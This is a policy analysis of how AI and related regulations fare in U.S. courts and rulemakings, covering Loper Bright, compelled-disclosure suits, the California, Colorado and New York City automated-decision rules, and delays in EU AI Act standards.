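### The SEC's climate disclosure rule

In March 2022 the SEC proposed that public companies report their climate risks and greenhouse gas emissions. The proposal drew more than 24,000 comments, according to Newsday. Supporters wanted reliable figures that investors could compare across companies. Opponents argued that the SEC lacked authority and that the rule would bury investors in unimportant information at great expense.

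The commissioners voted three to two on 6 March 2024 to adopt a narrower rule. It no longer required companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, as the Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* recounts. Only companies above a certain size had to report their own emissions, and only if those emissions were material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. Supplier emissions are hard to measure, so dropping that requirement may have been a correction as well as an attempt to make the rule safer in court.

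Companies and other opponents sued anyway, and on 4 April the SEC suspended the rule until the courts had decided. The largest companies would otherwise have had to start gathering the information for their 2025 financial years. After the presidential election changed its leadership, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. It told the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, that it would not reconsider the rule and wanted the judges to decide.

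SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw opposed this approach, arguing that an agency has to use the statutory procedure to repeal a rule, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Responds to Eighth Circuit* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Eighth Circuit put the case on hold until the agency either defended the rule or reconsidered it through notice and comment.

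In *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC eventually proposed to repeal the whole rule. It now agrees with the challengers that it exceeded its authority. Congress had let it add disclosures that were "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors", but the SEC argues that the specific items Congress listed limit what it can add. It also gives policy reasons, including the cost to companies. Public pension managers urged it to keep the rule because the information isn't always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

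No final repeal of the SEC's climate rule has appeared since the comment period closed in August, so the rule is probably still suspended as of early December 2026. If the SEC repeals it, investor advocates may file a new lawsuit, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

No court has decided whether the SEC's climate disclosure rule was lawful. The election did more to defeat it than any legal argument, but the lawsuits helped by keeping it suspended until the agency's leadership changed. The concession on suppliers' emissions didn't prevent those lawsuits, so officials who weaken a rule to protect it may end up with neither version.

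### What the Supreme Court changed for vague statutes

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for agencies to rely on vague statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected EPA's attempt to use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to make electricity producers shift from coal to cleaner sources. The majority applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance.

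An agency that tried to regulate frontier AI under a decades-old consumer or trade law would be vulnerable to this argument. The FRONTIER Act would be a much safer basis, since it orders the Under Secretary to license verifiers and set minimum requirements. The Under Secretary would still be vulnerable if he or she used the licensing rule for something much larger, such as a general ban on training models above a certain size.

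*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the Chevron doctrine, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may consider the agency's view, but it carries weight only as far as it persuades them.

The Court still allows Congress to give an agency discretion. Congress can do this by expressly telling the agency to define a term, asking it to fill in the details of a program, or using a flexible word such as "appropriate" in the statute. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and used it reasonably. General permission to write rules doesn't grant such discretion by itself, as one lawyer explained in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

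The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a modified model triggers new duties, so a judge should respect any reasonable criteria. But the Act doesn't make clear whether developers' published frameworks must meet the agency's minimum requirements. Unless Congress adds a sentence to clarify this, only a court has authority to settle the question, and it might give the Under Secretary's answer little weight.

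*Loper Bright* can also hurt companies, because a lenient reading of a statute gets no deference either. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 complained that the Federal Reserve had been too lenient in 2011, setting its cap on debit card fees too high. The usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule seemed to have expired before the truck stop opened, but the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A federal judge ruled against the fee cap in August 2025 but left it in place during an appeal.

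Under the *Corner Post* decision, an AI company founded in 2036 might be able to challenge a licensing rule from 2029. Some statutes, such as the Clean Air Act, give challengers a much shorter period that starts when the agency issues the rule, and Congress could do the same for AI.

Companies had hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would bring another restriction. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its lawmaking power by letting the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect from phone companies for a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. It kept the old test, which requires Congress only to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and held that the instruction to raise "sufficient" money for defined purposes met that test.

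A developer would probably lose if it argued that "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" provides no principle. The FRONTIER Act's definition of the phrase gives at least as much guidance as the instruction the Court accepted. Inside EPA reports that the D.C. Circuit also unanimously rejected a similar challenge to EPA's power over hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, though the manufacturer asked the full court to reconsider.

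### Results since *Loper Bright*

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a report for the Center for Progressive Reform, is the most detailed count of cases since the decision. It covers 91 lower-court rulings from the first 14 months and counts a ruling as a win for the agency if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute.

| How the court approached the statute | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
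|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The wording was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The wording was unclear and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| **All** | **91** | **52** | **57%** |

The gap between 89% and 55% suggests that Congress can protect a rule by explicitly giving the agency discretion. But judges decide which category a case belongs in, and a judge who already agrees with the agency may be more willing to find that Congress gave it a choice. The wording may therefore matter less than the table implies. Even when the agency won on the meaning of the statute, courts threw out a few of these rules for other reasons.

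Goodwin and Holm compare agencies' overall win rate of 57% with earlier studies in which agencies won more than 70% of cases under the *Chevron* doctrine. The comparison is rough because companies may now bring weaker cases, expecting better odds, which would raise the agencies' win rate and hide part of the change. Agencies may also have written their newest rules more cautiously.

In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation treats the decline as a success because it thinks judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers. Government lawyers doubt that much has changed. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) cites a Justice Department attorney who reported that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Both accounts could be true, since agencies whose win rate has fallen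 to 57% still win most of their cases.

Judges also differ over how much an agency's expertise should count. By July 2025 the federal appeals courts had started to diverge on this question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025). The difference may not matter much in practice, because Goodwin and Holm found that agencies won eight of the 15 unclear cases in which the court considered their expertise or consistency, about the same share as in the other unclear cases.

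### Free speech and compelled disclosure

Much AI legislation requires developers to publish information. Companies can challenge these requirements under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are most tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, and they become stricter the closer the required statement is to opinion or a disputed subject.

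Part of an SEC rule under Dodd-Frank failed for this reason. Congress wanted companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the rule but struck down a requirement that companies state publicly that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges thought this forced companies to confess moral responsibility for a war.

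The first important AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

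In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. xAI had cited general matters, such as the size of its datasets and how it cleans them, without identifying particular secrets. The judge treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny xAI had requested. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI came closest to winning on its free-speech claim. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the judge decided only that xAI was unlikely to succeed, so the law could still be struck down.

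xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court in July that the summaries help consumers compare products and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports transparency, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. The appeal could affect AI disclosure laws well beyond California. Lawfare warns that the doctrine is becoming less predictable and that the drafting of these laws matters more than many policymakers assume.

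Two disputes over social media laws show that whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge depends heavily on what it makes a company say. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech. But in August 2026 a federal judge upheld a New York law requiring platforms to disclose their content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*. The laws were similar, so an AI company can't easily predict which approach a judge will follow.

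Government-mandated warnings are harder to defend. In October 2026, a lawsuit challenged California's requirement that social media platforms display mental-health warnings (Bilyk 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). Calvert (2026) argues in *The Right Not to Speak* that such warnings are subjective and force companies to express the state's viewpoint. A rule requiring developers to warn users of a possible catastrophe would face the same objection.

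These cases suggest that an FTC rule under H.R. 8094 could safely require a developer to publish the computing power it used, which is a fact about the product. A requirement to publish its own estimate of catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge, because experts disagree about how to make one. To avoid a lawsuit, an agency might therefore require only facts. Its rule would be more secure, but the public would learn more about how a developer built its model than about how dangerous the developer believed it to be.

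## AI rulemakings in the United States so far

A few American governments have tried to turn a general law or order about AI into binding rules. California, Colorado and New York City wrote rules for software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The two states call this automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. In 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report regularly on their work. All four disappointed supporters of regulation, but companies' lobbying of agencies explains only some of the disappointment.

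### California's privacy agency

California voters passed Proposition 24 in November 2020. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules that would let people opt out of businesses' use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and find out how the technology had affected them. The measure didn't define ADMT, so the agency had to decide which software the rights covered. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this part of the law "essentially a placeholder".

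The California Privacy Protection Agency had until 1 July 2022 to adopt rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It worked on other privacy rules first, invited comments on ADMT in February 2023 and published an early draft that November. It didn't begin the formal process until November 2024, more than two years after the deadline. The right to opt out of ADMT meant little without rules, so businesses had almost nothing to comply with in the meantime.

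The 2023 draft covered technology that businesses used to "facilitate" human decisions. The formal 2024 proposal covered only technology used to "substantially facilitate" them, meaning that its output was a key factor in the decision. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition again, to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the May text with the previous one and listed many other cuts. The table shows the main ones. Its last row comes from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

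| Subject | Before May 2025 | May 2025 text, adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Facilitates or replaces a human decision | Replaces or substantially replaces it |
| Decisions covered | Also included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Advertising | People could opt out of ads that a business targeted with its own data | Removed |
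| Training a system | Risk assessment if the system could be used for certain purposes | Risk assessment only if the business intends such a use |
| Artificial intelligence | Training some AI systems could trigger a risk assessment | All references removed |
| Reporting | Businesses send the agency short versions of their risk assessments | Businesses send a report only if officials ask |
| Data quality | Businesses explain how they ensure it | Businesses identify and document the data they use |

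Suppose an employer's software scores 500 job applicants and a manager uses the scores to choose 20 for interviews. The 2024 proposal would have covered the software if the score was a key factor in the choice. The final rules don't cover it if the manager knows how to interpret the score, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. A manager who simply approves the top 20 doesn't meet that test, so the software would still be covered. But outsiders will rarely know how carefully a manager read the applications, and critics expect businesses to claim that their tools are only advisory.

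Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. They also predicted that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. If both estimates describe the same rules, total costs fell by 83% and the number of covered businesses by 90%, so the average cost per covered business rose by about 70%. Most of the saving seems to have come from exempting businesses rather than reducing the duties of the rest, although the remaining businesses may also be larger than average.

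Davis Wright Tremaine gives much higher figures, $3.4 billion before the changes and about $1.2 billion after. These probably cover the whole package, which included cybersecurity audits, while the lower figures probably cover only the ADMT rules. Over ten years, the package's estimated cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. IAPP reports that the agency put the benefits of the final package at $282 billion, mostly from reduced crime. The industry group TechNet thought the estimated benefits were overblown. Even if accurate, the estimates cover only the rules the agency kept, so they can't show whether it was right to drop the others.

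### Who pressed the agency

Businesses and their associations submitted about 90% of the comments on the early drafts, according to Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director. Soltani later left, as did Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules. Consumer groups had regarded both as allies.

By the California privacy agency's board meeting on 4 April 2025, business lobbyists and state legislators had stepped up their opposition, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, warned that if the agency passed the rules, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". The board told staff to narrow the text. Nearly 30 unions and digital rights and privacy groups then urged the agency to keep regulating AI. About a week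 later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in support of the cuts, arguing that the agency could carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate".

Staff published the new text on 30 April. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, praised their work but observed that the text favored businesses more than the board had requested in early April. "We've really cut to the bone," she said, referring to what the statute required. Mactaggart still considered the rules too broad. The governor's letter arrived after the board gave its instructions and before staff published the text, so it may explain why staff went further than the board had asked, but they could also have chosen to do so on their own.

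The agency then received hundreds of comments in a second round. It changed nothing in response, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The board adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July 2025. TechNet still thought them overly broad, and labor groups thought they did too little for workers. The board had made the important choices in April, after the first round. It may have been reluctant to reopen them because it had only until November to approve the package and send it to the state office that reviews regulations.

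Businesses must comply with the ADMT rules from 1 January 2027, four and a half years after the agency was supposed to finish them. Businesses required to assess their privacy risks have until the end of 2027 to do so, and the smallest businesses that need cybersecurity audits have until April 2030.

The case that the agency corrected its own mistakes is fairly strong on some points. Proposition 24 gave people a right to opt out of advertising based on data that companies share with each other. It didn't mention a similar right for ads that a company targets with its own data, so the agency would have had trouble defending its proposed opt-out for those ads in court. Board members removed the term "artificial intelligence" not only because of cost but also to leave the legislature room to write a general AI law, which is normally a legislature's job.

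The narrower definition of ADMT is harder to justify as a correction, because Proposition 24 refers to businesses' "use" of the technology, and that word doesn't exclude software that strongly influences a human decision. Voters had also approved risk assessments with the goal of "restricting or prohibiting" data practices whose risks outweigh their benefits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued that the final rules didn't achieve this. That goal gives researchers a better baseline for judging the final rules than most of Proposition 24 does, though people could still disagree about which practices were too risky.

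California fits Potter's theory poorly, since the theory suggests that a specialist privacy agency would protect its rules. The agency was less independent of its critics than one might expect from its mission, because the governor appoints two of its five board members and legislative leaders appoint another two.

### Colorado replaces its act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, SB 24-205. It required developers and deployers (the businesses that use an AI system) to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Deployers also had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' impact. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

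Almost immediately after signing the act, Governor Jared Polis promised in a joint letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have enforced it, also signed the letter. Businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree on changes in 2025, so the legislature postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a working group, which proposed a replacement in March 2026.

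The U.S. Justice Department got involved late, joining xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act in April (Davis Polk, 2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The working group had already proposed a replacement by then, so the court order can't have prompted the new act, but it may have made defenders of the old one more willing to settle.

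The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, before the old act had taken effect. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments. Deployers must instead tell people when they use ADMT to influence an important decision. Anyone refused a job or loan, for example, can then ask for an explanation, correct inaccurate data and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

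The new act is broader than the old one in at least one respect. Davis Polk points out that it covers decisions that merely "relate to" a person's access to work, housing and similar things, while the old act required a significant effect. A coalition of labor and consumer groups supported the new act as a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but thought it did "nowhere near enough". Rodriguez concluded that everybody had both lost and won.

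### Colorado's attorney general writes the rules

The new act requires the attorney general to write rules on what deployers must tell people after an unfavorable decision and on how people can exercise their rights. Rules on the rest of the act are optional. Weiser's office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a draft on 11 August 2026, 89 days after Polis signed the act. An agency can apparently draft rules quickly, at least when a state legislature sets a deadline and no equivalent of OIRA has to review the draft twice.

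The act covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a negligible factor and asked the public to choose between them:

- Standard 1 would exclude a tool only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", even if other factors mattered more;
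- Standard 2 could exclude a tool whenever independent factors "played a significantly larger role" in the decision.

Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a poor risk score. An employee also calls previous landlords and checks the applicant's income, then rejects the application, giving these checks much more weight than the score. Standard 1 would probably cover the software, but Standard 2 might not. Under either standard, the attorney general would presume that the score influenced the decision if the employee saw it and the outcome matched. The landlord could rebut this presumption under Standard 1 by showing that the employee had recorded a decision before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, it could be enough to show that the employee had independently reviewed substantial other information and had the knowledge and authority to decide.

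Before the draft appeared, technology companies had asked for a much narrower test. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, cited California's "replace or substantially replace" as a reason to tighten Colorado's threshold. After the draft came out, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objected that the draft's definitions were broader than California's. Industry can thus use a concession in one state to argue for one in another. But this argument has limited force in Colorado because the legislature wrote "non-de minimis" into the statute, and the attorney general can't replace those words with California's.

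Business lawyers thought the draft rules added duties beyond those in the act. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned employers that the rules would create more work than they might expect from the statute. Where feasible, a person reviewing a decision would have to be independent of whoever made it and able to work without the tool's help. Deployers would have to complete a review within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision in the meantime. Ogletree Deakins (2026), another law firm that advises employers, also concluded that the draft expanded the right to human review.

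The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would restore one requirement from the old act, SB 24-205, which would have made deployers state the principal reasons for an unfavorable decision. SB 26-189 omits this from its list of what the notices must contain. Under the rules, a bank could no longer explain a refusal just by citing its internal standards, but it could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. The legislature told the attorney general to clarify the contents of these notices, so he can argue that the requirement is lawful. A vague statute doesn't always lead to weaker rules, because an agency can also use the vagueness to restore something the legislature dropped.

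### The redraft, the hearing and the start date

According to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Weiser's office had promised any redraft by 23 September but dated it 6 October. The August draft had proposed two versions of the standard, and the office chose Standard 2, the one easier on businesses, so it retreated only from the stricter version. It also accepted a consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade, as evidence that a tool hadn't influenced a decision.

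The redraft kept the presumption that a tool influenced a decision when the two agree. Crenshaw objects that this "penalizes accuracy", because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer as the tool for separate reasons. The objection is reasonable, since a good tool and a good reviewer should often agree. But it also makes sense to ask the reviewer's employer for the evidence, because the employer has the records that would show what happened and a rejected applicant doesn't.

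A similar dispute concerns the redraft's requirement that deployers name the sources of a person's data. The act mentions the "types, categories, and sources" of data, and Crenshaw argues that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if deployers had to name every source. He also thinks a business that makes many decisions may be unable to trace each source. However, a tenant with a false eviction on file can't easily correct it if the landlord discloses only that the data came from "public records".

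Businesses also wanted more time. The attorney general's office kept the start date of 1 January but wrote in its cover letter that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw called this too vague to plan around and asked for twelve months after the final rules were published, or at least staged dates. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short timetable at the hearing on 26 October. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. EPIC's lawyer testified that many draft provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

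No final rules seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although the act requires the attorney general to adopt them before 1 January, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The consequences of missing that date will depend on whether the act can take effect without the rules. Davis Polk told clients that the act takes effect on 1 January "provided" that the attorney general has completed them. The effective-date section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the date and applies the act to decisions made from then on, without that condition.

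Davis Polk's reading therefore looks wrong, and businesses probably can't escape the statute by delaying the rules, though they could still avoid the duties the draft rules add. Businesses that had to comply without final rules would have to guess what "materially influence" meant, so many have a reason to want the rules finished.

Enforcement may matter more than the rules' wording. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and consumer-rights duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to fix any fixable violation before he acts. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act in the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, and his promise of lenient enforcement doesn't bind his successor, who could be stricter or could extend the leniency for years without changing the rules.

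### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in choosing candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly. Under its rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose an employer gives an interview 34% of the weight, a software score 33% and a written test 33%. The rules don't cover the score, though most people would think it substantially assists the decision. Moving two percentage points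 from the interview to the score would bring it under the rules.

The department's first proposal, in September 2022, already contained this definition, so comparing that proposal with the final rule of April 2023 would miss the most important narrowing. The department may have written the definition in response to employers, or because it wanted a test that employers could apply without guessing. Not all of its later changes favored industry. The final rule broadened the definition of machine learning, for instance. The department also postponed enforcement from January to July 2023 while it dealt with many comments.

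Few employers appear to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer that thinks its tool falls outside the definition doesn't have to publish anything, including its reasons, so a missing document doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The researchers called the absence of documents "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

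The city did little to find out which was which. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used, so a regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss most violations. The narrow rules and passive enforcement made each other worse, and someone reading only the published rules would miss the enforcement problem.

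### The federal reporting proposal

A federal rule proposed in 2024 covered the kind of company that the FRONTIER Act would regulate. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law meant to secure supplies for national defense, to collect information from developers of the most powerful AI models. On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule, which would require regular reports from these developers.

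The proposal would have applied to any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or planned to within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. These companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and then answer its questions about matters such as cybersecurity and safety test results, but the rule wouldn't have required developers to make their models safer.

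The comment period closed after a month. The bureau hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it hasn't issued one since. Critics, including Republican senators, had argued that a defense production law was a poor basis for regulating AI, but no court ruled on that argument.

Industry comments can't have been the main cause of this failure. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, two months before the bureau published its proposal. Some technology investors supported Trump partly because of his views on AI, so the industry may have influenced the outcome through the election instead of the rulemaking. The order was also easy to undo, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new president could not remove the duty to have rules without Congress.

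### Where the weakening happened

The only agency that clearly retreated from its own published proposal under industry pressure was in California, though politicians there pressed for the same changes.

| Case | Where most of the weakening happened | Who pressed for it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In the agency, after the first formal comments | Business groups, legislators and the governor | Compliance four and a half years after the rules were due |
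| Colorado | In the legislature, before any rules existed | Business groups and the governor, later the federal government | Start moved back 11 months |
| New York City | In the agency's first proposal, then in enforcement | Unclear | Enforcement about six months late |
| Federal reporting | No final rule | A new president | Indefinite |

The largest loss in Colorado came when the legislature replaced the statute, so a study of rulemaking alone would miss it. The attorney general later proposed rules stricter than the new statute seemed to require. A legislature can also replace a law that, like SB 53, puts most duties in the statute.

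Elected officials played a larger part in these cases than most theories of capture suggest. Newsom and Polis may have been helping companies, or they may have sincerely worried about jobs and investment in their states. California and Colorado also fit Olson's theory poorly, because unions, consumer groups and journalists followed both disputes closely and the rules were narrowed anyway. Public attention may have prevented deeper cuts, but testing that would require a comparable rulemaking that drew little attention, and none exists.

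In the two states and New York City, much of the argument was about how much human involvement exempts a tool from the rules. Companies could gain more by narrowing the definition of a covered tool than by winning lighter duties, because a business outside the definition has no duties. The corresponding provisions in the FRONTIER Act are the coverage thresholds and the criteria for a substantially modified model, so these are a good place to look first for early signs of dilution.

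Four cases are too few to establish how often AI rules weaken. If half of all such efforts ended up weaker than they began, four out of four would weaken about 6% of the time by chance. If the true rate were 70%, it would happen 24% of the time, so the cases are compatible with very different rates. The cases also aren't independent, because some of the same trade associations lobbied in more than one state, and CCIA used California's rules as an argument in Colorado. Well-known disputes may also be more likely to end in retreat than rules that nobody contests.

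The cases may also be poor guides to frontier AI because only the federal proposal covered frontier developers, and it didn't last long enough to show what those companies could have changed in it. The state and city rules affect thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, many of which have never built an AI system, and politicians worried about the cost to them.

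## Technical standards and delay under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies, whereas public agencies wrote it in the American cases. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and education as well as AI that controls the safety of products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The risk that remains after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable", the same undefined word that the FRONTIER Act relies on.

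The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the EU has written product-safety laws with only "essential requirements" since 1985. The Commission asks a standards body to write the technical detail, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators must treat it as meeting the matching requirement unless they can show otherwise.

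A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy, but the Act sets no acceptable error rate or method of measuring it. A standard could specify the tests to run and the records to keep, and a company that followed it could sell its product with little legal doubt. Without a standard, the company would have to decide what "appropriate" meant and be ready to defend its decision. Most sellers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so often no outsider would check that decision before the product went on sale.

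The AI Act's high-risk duties don't legally depend on the standards, whereas verification under the FRONTIER Act can't begin until the government licenses a verifier. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties anyway.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. The rest were still in development.

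The original deadline was probably unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed less than two. It also requested the standards more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts started work on requirements that legislators were still changing. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

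Companies seem to have added to the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a dispute over the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked on both the international and the European committees recalled that large American technology companies pushed hard to make it Europe's quality management standard. But 42001 addresses risks to the organization that uses it, rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the AI Act covers. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The European committee eventually agreed to go through 42001 line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable.

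The companies apparently lost the argument but delayed the standard. Some interviewees suspected that delay was the aim. A more innocent explanation is that a company already following ISO/IEC 42001 elsewhere would have saved money if Europe had accepted it. CEN and CENELEC finished the quality management standard before any of the others, so this dispute can't explain why the rest are even later.

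According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 to help the AI committee deliver its standards. The standards bodies also decided that they could publish a standard without the usual final vote if its public consultation succeeded, and that a small group of experts could finish the most delayed drafts. These shortcuts save time but reduce the wide participation that is supposed to justify leaving the work to a private body.

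If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, though it might issue guidance. So CEN and CENELEC had little reason to fear that it would take over their work. In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for all the standards it requests and clearer terms for using common specifications, hoping to cut the average time to four years.

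### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who claimed to work on it and adding some whom others had named.

| Employer or background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
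| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group adds the first two rows and reports that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Consultants may well speak for corporate clients, but they don't have to disclose their clients. The search also missed more than a quarter of the committee, since the Commission knew of over 200 registered experts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts more than 1,000 contributors, a figure that seems to include people who work through the national bodies.

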